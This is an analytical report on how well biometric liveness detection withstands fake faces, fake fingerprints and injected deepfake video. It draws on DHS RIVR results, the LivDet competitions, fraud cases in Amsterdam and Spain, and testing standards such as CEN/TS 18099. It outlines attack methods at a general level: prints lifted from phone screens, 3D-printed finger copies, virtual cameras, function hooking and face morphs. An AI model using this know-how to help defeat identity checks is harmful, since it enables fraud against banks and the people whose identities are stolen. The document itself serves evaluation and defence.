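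According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active systems met DHS's limit for missed attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. Only two of the other 11 passive systems came close. In total, 14 of the 18 systems exceeded the limit.

DHS published the results under aliases, but several companies have since identified their own entries:

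| Company and alias | Type | Attack miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io, PAD-A2 | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia Public Security, PAD-A5 | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision, PAD-P9 | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy.io's system had the best security but exceeded the 5% limit for false alarms. Paravision's results look best overall, though its system again worked on stored images.

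Each company emphasises the part of the test that suits its product. Paravision argues that passive detection is no longer the weaker option. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) stresses that only the active test covers the whole capture process with real users. Aware (2026) similarly argues that the passive test gives a more limited view of the risk.

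Aware's announcement also shows how a company can report selectively without saying anything false. Aware says no class A or B attack got past its active system, and no class C attack got past its passive one. Identy.io says its system was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack. If that is right, some class C attacks must have got past Aware's active system, and some class A or B attacks must have got past its passive one.

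### 99.99% of impostors and 53% of attacks

At a webinar on 30 September 2026, DHS summarised RIVR-1 with two security figures. Selfie matching detected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts, but the median liveness system detected 53% of presentations of the attack most successful against the tested systems (Biometric Update, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*).

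The matching and liveness figures measure different things, so they don't show that matching is nearly perfect and liveness detection no better than chance. The matching test used zero-effort impostors, meaning that the software compared volunteers' selfies with other volunteers' documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports 1,632 volunteers. Comparing each of them with all the others gives about 2.7 million pairs, and the test used three phones, so these comparisons probably account for most or all of the 7.8 million attempts.

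The 99.99% also follows largely from the rally's goal for matchers, which was a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. A matcher that meets this goal exactly rejects 99.99% of strangers. The median matcher's achievement was to still accept 99% of genuine users.

The 53% is a worst case, because DHS picked the most successful attack and left out those that systems handled better. It doesn't mean that 47% of real attacks succeed, since attackers may use other methods, and it doesn't account for how much this attack costs. Results also varied between systems, with half doing at least that well and the best doing far better.

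A fairer comparison follows the same attacker through both checks. Most of the numbers below come from the DHS figures. The 98% is the share of unmasked copies that ArcFace accepted in the 2021 study by Fang and colleagues.

| Attacker | Passes liveness detection | Passes the matcher | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger showing his own face | 96% | 0.01% | about 0.01% |
| Someone using the most successful attack | 47% | 98% | 46% |

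The last row is a rough estimate, because it combines two studies and assumes that the attack reproduces the victim's face as well as a photo does. By this estimate, the matcher reduces this attacker's chances only slightly, from 47% to 46%.

According to the same webinar, the median system accepted 79% of genuine documents, 99% of genuine selfies in the matching test and 96% in the liveness test. The product of these rates is 75%, which agrees with DHS's finding that about one genuine user in four failed to complete the whole process. Most of these failures came from the document check, so a stricter liveness detector would not be the main source of frustration unless its false alarm rate rose considerably.

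### Impostors who resemble their target

Liveness detection doesn't help against an impostor who uses his own face with someone else's identity card. He is alive and present, so only the matcher can stop him, and his chance of getting past it depends on which card he has.

In RIVTD, impostors who matched their target's demographics were 10 times more successful than random ones. In RIVR-1, the false match rate for such impostors was 11 times higher on the median system, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of the 16 matchers kept that rate acceptable.

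The increase is expected, because an average over all pairs of people includes many that are easy to tell apart, such as a young woman and an old man, and leaving those out raises the average. But the higher rate is closer to what a thief can achieve. If the normal false match rate is 0.01%, the rate for similar people is about 0.11%. A thief with 100 stolen cards from random people then has a 1% chance of matching at least one of them, and about a 10% chance if the cards come from people like him.

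The best matchers largely avoid this problem. Shufti, an identity verification company, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people, or 0.02%. Paravision says it was the only company to keep this rate below 0.01% while meeting all the rally's other goals for matchers. These impostors shared only broad characteristics with their targets, so the results don't cover someone who searches for an individual double or uses make-up to improve the resemblance.

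### Comparing the two rounds

The number of perfect passive systems fell from two to none between the two rounds, but the rounds differ in too many ways to treat this as a sign that attackers are winning.

| | RIVTD | RIVR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 6 active, 15 passive | 6 active, 12 passive |
| Limit for false alarms | 3% | 5% |
| Limit for missed attacks | 3% | at least 3.3% |
| Active systems within the false alarm limit | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
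| Passive systems within the false alarm limit | 9 of 15 | 8 of 12 |
| Systems that stopped every attack | 2 active, 2 passive | 1 active |

Idemia's active system passed RIVR-1 with 3.3% of attacks missed and a false alarm rate of 4.8%, so the limit for missed attacks must have been at least 3.3%. The system would have failed on both measures under the earlier round's limits. It is therefore not evidence of progress that two active systems, including Idemia's, met the false alarm limit in RIVR-1.

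Idemia took part in both rounds, so its results allow a slightly closer comparison. Its active system missed no attacks in RIVTD and 3.3% in RIVR-1. The increase could be due to harder attacks, a change in the software, or chance if the number of attacks was small. Whatever the cause, a system that catches every attack in one round can miss some in the next.

The aliases make other comparisons harder. PAD-P9 was the best passive system in both rounds, or close to it, but the name belonged to ID R&D in RIVTD, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports, and to Paravision in RIVR-1. Companies with poor results have little reason to identify themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether the weak systems from the first round improved or dropped out.

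Arun Vemury, a biometrics adviser at DHS, suggests that matching did so much better than the other technologies in RIVTD because the government has tested face matchers independently for decades and given developers feedback. Liveness detection has had much less of both, he says in HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, and he expects similar gains once it is tested regularly.

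The history of matching partly supports him, but matchers had the same task every year, whereas attackers change their methods to get past liveness detectors. Over those years, the leading matchers also improved mainly on genuine users and barely on morphs, which suggests that regular testing won't automatically make software resistant to deliberate attacks.

### RIVR-2 and the deepfake track

DHS announced the second rally, RIVR-2, on 21 September 2026. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) describes it as expanding the testing to explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Applications for the liveness track are due to open in December, and testing will run into 2027. DHS plans to hold about two rounds a year.

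DHS also plans to update the attacks regularly. This makes the results more relevant to current threats but makes progress harder to measure, because a rise in miss rates could mean worse software or better attacks. DHS could separate the two by keeping some attacks unchanged from round to round, as NIST did with its handmade morphs. It could also run last year's passive systems on this year's images, but doing the same for active systems would require people to repeat the attacks.

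A separate experimental track, RIVR-X, covers deepfakes, which are faces generated or altered by AI. It will test which generation methods are hard to detect and whether a detector that works on one method also works on others. DHS will ask each company that enters a detector to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own software catches but other detectors may miss.

This is a clever way to collect difficult examples, since each company has a reason to look for its competitors' weaknesses. But each detector is certain to catch the images its own company contributed. If ten companies contribute 1,000 images each, that is a tenth of the test, so DHS would need to leave out a company's own images when scoring that company's detector.

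A deeper problem is that this method collects only images that at least one detector can catch, so it misses the most dangerous deepfakes, which fool all of them. DHS is also asking other organisations for attack data, which could fill part of the gap. A test of images also can't show whether a system would detect that someone had bypassed its camera to feed them in. Detecting that requires different defences.

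Companies in RIVR-2 will still appear under aliases unless they choose to identify themselves. DHS expects to publish company names by default from RIVR-3 onward. A company with a poor result would then have to explain it to customers, which would give it a stronger reason to fix the problem but also a reason not to enter. Much will depend on whether buyers start asking for a RIVR result before signing a contract.

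### Pass-or-fail certificates

Most buyers currently rely on a simpler test, in which a company pays a laboratory such as iBeta to attack its product. If the product passes, the laboratory issues a letter that the company can show to customers. FaceTec (2025) lists several such letters for its own software. One from the laboratory Ingenium, dated 20 November 2025, records a miss rate of 0% on masks for a specific version of the software on Android phones.

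A letter like this names the company and the version, which the results of the first two DHS rounds did not. A company can also order a test without waiting for the next round. A recent certificate may be enough for a buyer who only wants to exclude products that a printed photo can fool.

But a certificate doesn't help a buyer much in choosing between two certified products. If both passed with a miss rate of 0%, the buyer can't tell which would do better against harder attacks. A company that fails has no letter to publish and can try again, so the public record contains only successes. RIVR ran all its systems in the same test and published the bad results along with the good ones, though it hid the names.

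Identy.io says its face software passed two levels of iBeta's laboratory tests without missing an attack or rejecting a genuine user. In the later RIVR-1 test, the software again missed no attacks, including some in a more sophisticated class, but it rejected 6% of genuine users.

Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* argues that laboratory certificates are a useful baseline but that RIVR is the better guide for buyers. Paravision has an interest in this conclusion because it did very well in RIVR-1, but the differences between 18 systems in the same test support it. Both kinds of result apply only to the version the testers received. A company that updates its app every month could have changed the detector several times before the next RIVR round, and many more times before it renews a certificate.

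## Fake fingerprints: the LivDet competitions since 2009

A fake finger can pass a fingerprint matcher for the same reason that a printed photo can pass a face matcher. A good copy of someone's ridges has minutiae in the same places as the real finger, and because the matcher tolerates light pressure, dry skin and small cuts, it also tolerates some flaws in the copy. Unlike a master fingerprint, a fake finger copies one person's print.

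Researchers have known about fake fingerprints since at least 1998, when Willis and Lee used them to fool four of six fingerprint readers. For the next decade, each laboratory tested its detectors on its own small collection of fakes, so nobody could compare the results. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues, 2016) gives this as a reason for starting LivDet, a public competition for fingerprint liveness detectors.

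### Signs of a live finger

Some fingerprint readers have extra sensors that measure sweat, pulse or blood pressure, while software detectors use only the image. Ghiani and colleagues describe two of the older cues in these images. Sweat makes the ridges of live fingers look patchy, and fake fingers can leave grains in the valleys between the ridges. Newer detectors, like those for faces, are mostly neural networks that learn their own cues.

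Extra sensors may catch more fakes, but Mura, Orrù and colleagues (2018), in *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017*, point out that software is easier to update once attackers have found a way around it. Attackers will keep looking for ways around detectors, and some of the fakes that fooled every detector in a 2021 test even reproduced the pores.

### A competition with secret test fakes

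The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University founded LivDet in 2009, and it has taken place every two years since. Hochschule Darmstadt is helping run the 2025 edition, according to Biometric Update's *Fingerprint biometric liveness software entries invited for LivDet 2025 round 2*. Companies and universities submit software, and the organisers test it on prints they have kept secret. The two founding universities don't compete. The University of Cagliari stresses that LivDet is not an official quality certification.

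From 2009 to 2023, the organisers gave entrants a training set of real and fake prints. In the first three editions, the test fakes were made of essentially the same materials as the training fakes, so a detector could do well by learning what those materials looked like. The organisers added some unfamiliar materials to the test in 2015 and used only unfamiliar ones from 2017 to 2023. In 2017 they also had different people make the training and test sets, because a detector's attacker is not the person who trained it. In 2025 they supplied no training data, so entrants had to find their own.

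The table gives the highest overall accuracy that the organisers reported for any detector.

| Edition | Entries | Scanners | Test fakes of a kind seen in training? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17 | 3 | No, new materials | 95.3% |
| 2019 | 12 | 3 | No, new materials | 96.2% |
| 2021 | 23 | 2 | No, new materials, and half the fakes made by a new method | 93.8% |
| 2023 | 17 | 4, two of them undisclosed | No, new materials | 97.5% |
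| 2025 | 3 | 2 | Partly, as entrants chose their own training data | 89.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all prints, real and fake, that the detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. If w is the share of fakes in the test:

accuracy = 1 − w × miss rate − (1 − w) × false alarm rate

This measure can make a useless detector look mediocre. In 2023, an entry from the University of Naples accepted every fake from one of the undisclosed scanners as real but still scored 60%, because 60% of the prints in that test were real.

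Separate miss and false alarm rates are more informative. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) averages each rate over the three best entries in each edition. The miss rate rose from 12.5% in 2009 to 27.0% in 2011, then fell to 4.8% by 2019. The false alarm rate fell from 22.0% in 2009 to 4.2% in 2019. The test fakes became less familiar to the detectors over the same period, so the detectors probably improved more than these figures show.

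### The setback of 2021

In 2021 the average miss rate of the three best entries jumped back to 27.0%, while their false alarm rate fell to 1.1%. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, had introduced a new kind of fake.

Most earlier fakes came from volunteers who let the organisers copy their fingers. Cooperation gives the best copies, but a thief can rarely get it. In 2013 the organisers also copied prints that volunteers left on a surface, and those fakes were easier to detect. The 2021 edition used a newer method, ScreenSpoof, which starts from the prints people leave on their phone screens, and the training set contained no examples of it.

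The most accurate detector that year, from the Chinese company Megvii, missed 0.04% of the ordinary fakes and 28.66% of the ScreenSpoof fakes on one scanner. On the other, its miss rate rose from 2.72% to 13.62%.

ScreenSpoof was only part of the cause. The three best entries also missed 17.1% of the ordinary fakes, a much higher share than two years earlier. Micheletto and colleagues suspect this happened because the training set lacked a family of materials that appeared in the test.

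Scores fell between 2019 and 2021, more likely because the 2021 competition exposed an existing weakness than because detectors got worse. No earlier edition had tested how well detectors would cope with an attacker who tried something new, so the earlier scores probably overstated this ability.

The record accuracy of 2023 needs similar caution. The winning detector, from Peking University, missed under 1% of the ScreenSpoof fakes on the two disclosed scanners, but developers had known about that method for two years by then. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average entry missed 14.9% of fakes on the disclosed scanners and 39.6% on the undisclosed ones, for which the training set contained only real prints. The researchers describe the overall trend as a pause in rising accuracy.

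The drop to 89.0% in 2025 doesn't prove a decline either, because only three programs competed on the two scanners and Peking University's was not among them. One company, JIIOV, entered both editions, and both editions used the same model of Green Bit scanner. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 figures.

| JIIOV's detector | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fakes missed, Green Bit scanner | 28.6% | 6.5% |
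| ScreenSpoof fakes missed, Green Bit scanner | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy, all scanners | 90.1% | 88.3% |

The detector had become much better at catching one kind of fake and much worse at catching the other, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. JIIOV had changed its software and the organisers had changed their materials, and either or both could explain these figures.

Testing new detectors on old fakes would help, as it did with NIST's handmade morphs. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tests a new detector on the LivDet collections from 2019 and 2021, but those collections are public, so developers can tune their software to them. The University of Cagliari will not share the 2025 data in any form, so it could test future entries on the same secret fakes.

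### Phone cameras and computed changes

The 2025 edition also included contactless fingerprints, photographed with phones. The only entry in this part, from the German company Dermalog, classified at least 95% of prints correctly on three phone models, but its training data had included prints from the same phones. On a fourth phone model, it wrongly rejected 93% of the real fingers.

Orrù and colleagues also altered images of fake prints with adversarial changes computed on their own network. JIIOV's miss rate rose for four of the seven kinds of fake, in one case from 31% to 78%, but the miss rate of an entry from the Federal University of São Paulo didn't rise for any. As with adversarial patterns for faces, how well the changes transferred depended heavily on the target system. The organisers changed only image files, so the test doesn't show whether such a pattern would survive on a physical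 fake.

### Matcher and detector together

A fingerprint reader has to check both that a finger is real and that it belongs to the right person. Since 2019, LivDet has therefore asked entrants for a score that combines the two checks, as well as a liveness score. In *LivDet in Action*, Orrù, Casula and colleagues (2019) set out to find how a liveness detector's errors would affect the whole system.

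In the simplest design, the reader accepts a finger only if the matcher and the detector both accept it. If their errors are independent:

genuine users rejected = 1 − (1 − FNMR) × (1 − false alarm rate)

fakes accepted = share of fakes that match × miss rate

Suppose a matcher rejects 2% of genuine users, accepts 0.1% of strangers and accepts 90% of fakes. The detector flags 5% of live fingers as fake and misses 10% of fakes.

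| Who tries | Matcher accepts | Detector accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 98% | 95% | 93.1% |
| Stranger with a real finger | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% |
| Attacker with a fake of the right finger | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Adding the detector cuts the attacker's success rate from 90% to 9%, but it also raises the share of genuine users rejected from 2% to 6.9%. It barely changes how often strangers are accepted. The 9% could be slightly too low, because a well-made fake may be more likely both to match and to fool the detector. If every fake that got past the detector also matched, the attacker would succeed 10% of the time.

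Real entries don't always combine the two decisions this simply, and how they combine them can affect accuracy. In 2019, Zhejiang University of Technology submitted two versions of one program that both classified 95.2% of prints correctly as real or fake. As complete systems, one was 93.8% accurate and the other 62.1%.

In 2023 the complete systems rejected far more genuine users than ordinary matchers do. The organisers attributed this to adding a detector, but their own figures for the winning system don't support this explanation. On ordinary prints from the Green Bit scanner, the system rejected 15.2% of genuine users, but its detector wrongly flagged only 0.05% of real fingers. Nearly all of those rejections must have come from the matcher or from the way the system combined the scores.

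The 2025 results show how misleading the accuracy of a complete system can be:

| Entry | Genuine users rejected | Fakes accepted | Accuracy of complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal University of São Paulo | 99.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% |
| Dermalog | 18.8% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| JIIOV | 19.2% | 16.5% | 89.5% |

Four-fifths of the comparisons involved either a fake or a stranger, so a system that rejected everybody would have scored 80%. The São Paulo entry rejected almost everybody. Dermalog's result is hard to interpret because its detector missed 96% of the fakes in this part of the competition, but between 1% and 58% in another part that used the same two scanners. Even JIIOV's system, the best of the three, rejected nearly one genuine user in five and accepted one fake in six.

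### Cloned fingerprints on phones and laptops

LivDet's main contest uses stored images, but a separate series tests complete fingerprint readers with living people and physical fakes. The best reader in 2017, also from Dermalog, missed 1.6% of fakes overall and wrongly rejected 1.3% of real fingers, but it missed 10% of the fakes made of one material.

Consumer devices also differ in how many tries they allow. In 2020, Rascagneres and Ventura of Cisco's security group Talos tested cloned fingerprints on phones, laptops, a padlock and encrypted USB drives. In *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, they report an average success rate of about 80%, based on 20 attempts per device with their best copy. The average apparently covers only the devices they fooled at least once. A MacBook Pro unlocked 95% of the time.

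They failed with one Samsung phone, which also had trouble recognising real fingers, with both USB drives, and with all five Windows 10 computers. The computers all used the comparison software built into Windows, so those five failures are closer to one result than to five independent ones. These failures show that this particular copy didn't work, which is weaker evidence than a test with many kinds of fake.

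At a success rate of 80% per try, an attacker with a finished copy would almost certainly get in within five tries, the limit on Apple's devices. But the researchers needed months to make that copy, and they had to check more than 50 trial versions on a real sensor. An attacker who could check copies only on the victim's phone would soon run out of attempts. Samsung's phones allowed 50 tries in total, with pauses, and an Honor phone was still accepting attempts after more than 70. Rascagneres and Ventura concluded that fingerprints are enough protection for an ordinary person who loses a phone, but that likely targets of well-funded attackers should use a strong password.

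The ScreenSpoof results published a year later weaken one assumption behind that advice, namely that a good copy takes either the victim's cooperation or a lot of skill. Casula and colleagues call the method relatively simple, and people leave the prints it needs on the device a thief might steal. However, they tested it on two desktop scanners, one a model Italy uses at its borders, so their miss rates don't apply directly to phones.

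### Iris recognition

Iris recognition, which identifies people by the coloured ring of the eye, shows much the same pattern. A sister competition, LivDet-Iris, began in 2013. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) lists the best results of the 2017 edition. On familiar types of fake, the best entry missed 0.94% of attacks and wrongly rejected 0.59% of real eyes. On unfamiliar types, the best entry missed 3.64% of attacks and wrongly rejected 23.8% of real eyes. The 2020 edition added new attacks, including prosthetic eyes and eyes shown on a screen. Entrants could train on any data, but the organisers had not published any of the test samples. According to *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020), the best entry missed 59.1% of attacks, averaged over five types, and wrongly rejected 0.46% of real eyes. The organisers also opened the 2020 test protocol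 to everyone online, so developers can test a new detector without waiting for the next competition.

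## Fake video fed past the camera: injection attacks

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and puts false images or video into the system behind it, whereas a mask or fake finger has to fool the sensor. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, divides every injection attack into a method for getting the false data into the system and an instrument, which is the false image or video.

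The injected video may be a deepfake or an unaltered recording of the victim. Deepfakes can also be used without injection. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that police in Gujarat, India, arrested four people accused of using screens to play deepfake videos with blinking eyes during official identity checks. A genuine camera filmed those screens, so this was a presentation attack.

### Why a good spoof detector can miss it

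Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, explains why an attacker might inject a deepfake video rather than show it to the camera on a screen. Showing it on a screen reduces image quality, and the best liveness detectors easily recognise screens. Injecting the same video avoids both problems.

In NIST's 2023 test, detectors made more errors when the images left out the edge of the screen and the hands holding it. An injected video has no screen edge, hands or interference pattern. If it is an old recording of the victim, it also has no trace of forgery, because the camera filmed a living person. A detector that judges only whether the picture shows a live face would correctly accept it, so detecting the attack depends on evidence of where the video came from and when it was recorded.

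A 0% miss rate on prints, screens and masks is therefore little evidence that a system can detect injection. Laboratories run those tests under the ISO/IEC 30107 series, which covers only attacks at the sensor, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Some liveness detectors may still catch injected deepfakes, since a badly rendered mouth looks wrong whether or not it came through the camera, but confirming this requires a separate test.

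### Three entry points and six methods

Chris Allgrove, a co-founder of the testing laboratory Ingenium, set out where false video can enter at a conference in California in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), he named three places:

1. the camera feed;
2. the app or the device itself;
3. the connection between the app and the remote service that processes the images or makes the decision.

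He also sorted the methods into six classes. Four use a false or modified capture device: software virtual cameras, hardware virtual cameras, external video capture cards, and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on another computer. The other two replace images from a genuine camera. Function hooking intercepts them inside the software, and a man-in-the-middle attack replaces them as they pass between two parts of the system. Allgrove said emulators mostly don't work against injection detection.

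Encrypting the connection protects only the third place. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) points out that false video that enters at the capture stage travels through the secure connection like any other video. Even the third place may have no one responsible for it, because suppliers disagree about what they are responsible for. Allgrove said some might consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed it.

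Injection also scales better than spoofing. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove says the first injection attack is probably somewhat harder to set up, but that attackers can then repeat it in a way they can't with masks and photos.

### 47 bank accounts in Amsterdam

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, for fraud against the bank ABN AMRO. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* summarises the judgment. The fraud involved opening 47 accounts in other people's names. Criminals used accounts like these in scams where they posed as the bank's helpdesk.

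The bank asked new customers for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. In some applications, the selfie was a blend of the man's face and the face on the document, while in others the document photo was the blend. This made the two images resemble each other more than the two people did. Morphed passport photos work on the same principle.

Some of the documents came from people who had answered an advert for a flat and sent copies of their identity papers when asked, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Police found 39 identity documents and photos of bank cards on the man's phone.

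The defendant told the court that he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work and had sent photos and videos of himself to someone called "Mick" for cryptocurrency, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts*. He said he hadn't known until late September 2025 that he was helping to commit crimes. The judges ordered a further examination of his phone to test this account, according to Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*. They later convicted him, noting that the face shape, hair and beard in the images were his and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed.

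Prosecutors said false biometric data had been "injected" into a system and that the fraud involved false videos, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. The summary of the judgment describes manipulated images submitted to the bank, but doesn't specify which of Allgrove's three places they entered. The case is therefore well documented as a deepfake fraud, but somewhat less so as an injection attack.

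The bank began investigating in May 2025, after it noticed an account that had passed its checks with a woman's passport and a man's selfie, a mismatch that a clerk would probably have questioned. A year earlier, in *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (De Vree and Van Weyenberg, 2024), the finance minister had told parliament that a reported face-recognition fraud had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. The investigation has continued since the verdict, and Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* reports that police arrested a second suspect on 28 October.

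In a Spanish case, the suspect joined video calls with a company that issues digital certificates and used software to change his face in real time to match the photo on a forged identity card. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 people. The company had already flagged a series of suspicious requests when the face swap failed for a moment during one call and exposed his real face. Police haven't said how many attempts succeeded.

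An obvious mistake helped expose both frauds. Better fakes are less likely to reach a court, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

### Checks on the device and the camera

Some defences try to verify that the video came from a real camera on an untampered device. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), for example, describes a way to detect video that arrives through virtual camera software, whether it contains a prepared fake or a live face swap. The method can work even on a flawless fake, because it doesn't depend on finding faults in the face.

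A phone app can usually check more than a web page. According to ISO/IEC's draft, an app may have access to unprocessed images and to other sensors, such as the accelerometer, which records movement. If the phone moved but the picture stayed still, something is probably wrong.

Warning signs also come from the rest of the session. Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* cites a November 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US agency that combats financial crime. The alert lists location data that contradict the identity document and the use of a third-party webcam plug-in as reasons for suspicion, though neither proves fraud.

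The attacker owns the device, so he may be able to falsify what it reports to these checks. A camera that cryptographically signed its own images would be harder to imitate. Experts cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider this technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

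### Random challenges and reflections in the eye

A random challenge tests whether the video shows a live response. A recording made in advance fits only one of the possible sequences, as with random prompts to blink or turn the head. ISO/IEC's draft gives more than a hundred possible sequences as an example of enough variety to prevent attacks prepared in advance. It also recommends that the server choose the sequence and encrypt its instructions, since an attacker who learned them early could prepare a matching video.

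Asking someone to turn his head is much less useful against a live face swap, because the attacker turns his own head and the software puts the victim's face on it in the video. The recognition system needs a challenge that face-swap software handles badly.

Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, who spoke alongside Allgrove, gave reflections in the eye as an example. The user's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the camera records their reflections. An attacker would have to fake the right reflection at the right moment without knowing which shape comes next. The user doesn't have to do anything, which avoids some of the inconvenience of active checks.

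Schuckers says this makes attacks much harder, but Biometric Update's account gives no error rates. Glasses or bright sunlight might obscure the reflections, so a buyer would need to know how many genuine users fail as well as how many fakes get through.

### Analysis of the image

Software can also look for flaws in the video itself, such as an unexpected resolution or a blurred edge around the face. According to ISO/IEC's draft, this is particularly useful against live fakes, which usually have more flaws because the attacker has no time to correct them. A challenge can be designed to provoke such flaws, for instance by having the user move an object in front of their face.

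A random challenge can catch an unaltered recording, which image analysis can't. A check on the camera may catch both altered and unaltered video, but may fail if the attacker has modified the device. The draft therefore recommends combining defences. Each added defence can also reject more genuine users, as the liveness detector did when added to a fingerprint matcher.

### What iProov counted

The most widely repeated growth figures come from iProov, a London company that sells face verification. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports that injection attacks on iOS devices rose by 14% in the first half of 2025 and by 1,151% in the second half, each compared with the same half of 2024. It says the second-half rise contributed to an annual increase of 741%.

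News outlets disagree about that last figure. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* calls it the overall increase, while The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI driven identity attacks* applies it to iOS alone. Arithmetic makes the second reading plausible. All three percentages fit a single iOS series if the second half of 2024 had about 1.8 times as many attacks as the first, as in this invented example:

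| iOS attacks | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 | 114 | 14% |
| Second half | 177 | 2,214 | 1,151% |
| Whole year | 277 | 2,328 | 740% |

iProov's release gives percentages but no counts, so readers can't tell whether the company saw hundreds of attacks or millions. Allgrove says most injection attacks target Android, which makes it more likely that the number of iOS attacks was small to begin with.

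The figures come from iProov's own security centre, which combines observed attacks with other sources such as monitoring of criminal forums. An increase could partly reflect more customers or better detection. Attacks per million checks would be a more useful measure because it would account for growth in traffic. Biometric Update's *iProov tops 1M daily identity verifications as deepfake threats escalate* reports that the company's traffic passed a million checks a day and that it had discovered a new injection tool for iOS.

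Readers also can't safely multiply the annual increases together. Carta cites an iProov increase of 783% for 2024. If that figure and the 741% counted the same kind of attack, the total would have grown to about 74 times its starting level in two years, but nothing in the release shows that they did.

No public body appears to publish comparable figures. The closest is from an Interpol report on Africa, which found that AI played a part in 55% of cybercrimes reported there in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026). That category is far broader than injection attacks. The article also reports a sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, but a deepfake incident may not involve a biometric check.

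Forecasts need similar care. Biometric Update's preview of the standards work cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Its article *Identomat proves IAD capability with High-level certification against CEN/TS 18099* cites the same market report but gives 301 million attempted attacks and 4 billion checks for them. The preview seems to have confused the checks with the attacks.

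### How laboratories test resistance

The European Committee for Standardization published the first formal test method, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It is a technical specification with an initial life of three years. ISO/IEC 25456, the international standard based on it, is still in preparation, with publication planned for 2027.

The method is closer to a security audit than to the DHS tests. An evaluator tries to get one attack through, then tries to reproduce it. A second success is enough to establish a weakness, so the evaluator doesn't need thousands of attempts. The evaluator then rates the attack by the time, skill, equipment and access it required.

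ISO/IEC's draft of April 2025 sets these minimum requirements:

| Level | Kinds of false sample | Injection methods | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own declaration, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 person-days |

An attack rated above the level of the test doesn't count towards the result, so a product can pass at the substantial level even if the evaluator has found a more difficult attack that works. David Yambay of the laboratory iBeta explains in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) that an attack's rating drops as the skills or data it requires become easier to obtain. An attack that was too difficult to count one year might therefore count against the same product in a later test.

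Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports a test at the substantial level. The laboratory BixeLab made 900 attempts to bypass Idemia's software with ten kinds of false sample, and none succeeded. The software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine transactions (0.67%).

The result is good evidence that the software resists these ten kinds of sample, but it doesn't rule out an occasional success. If BixeLab divided its attempts equally, it made 90 with each kind. Even if these were independent, a true success rate of about 3% could still produce no successes in 90 attempts. An attacker with a 3% chance per attempt would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so limits on repeated attempts remain important.

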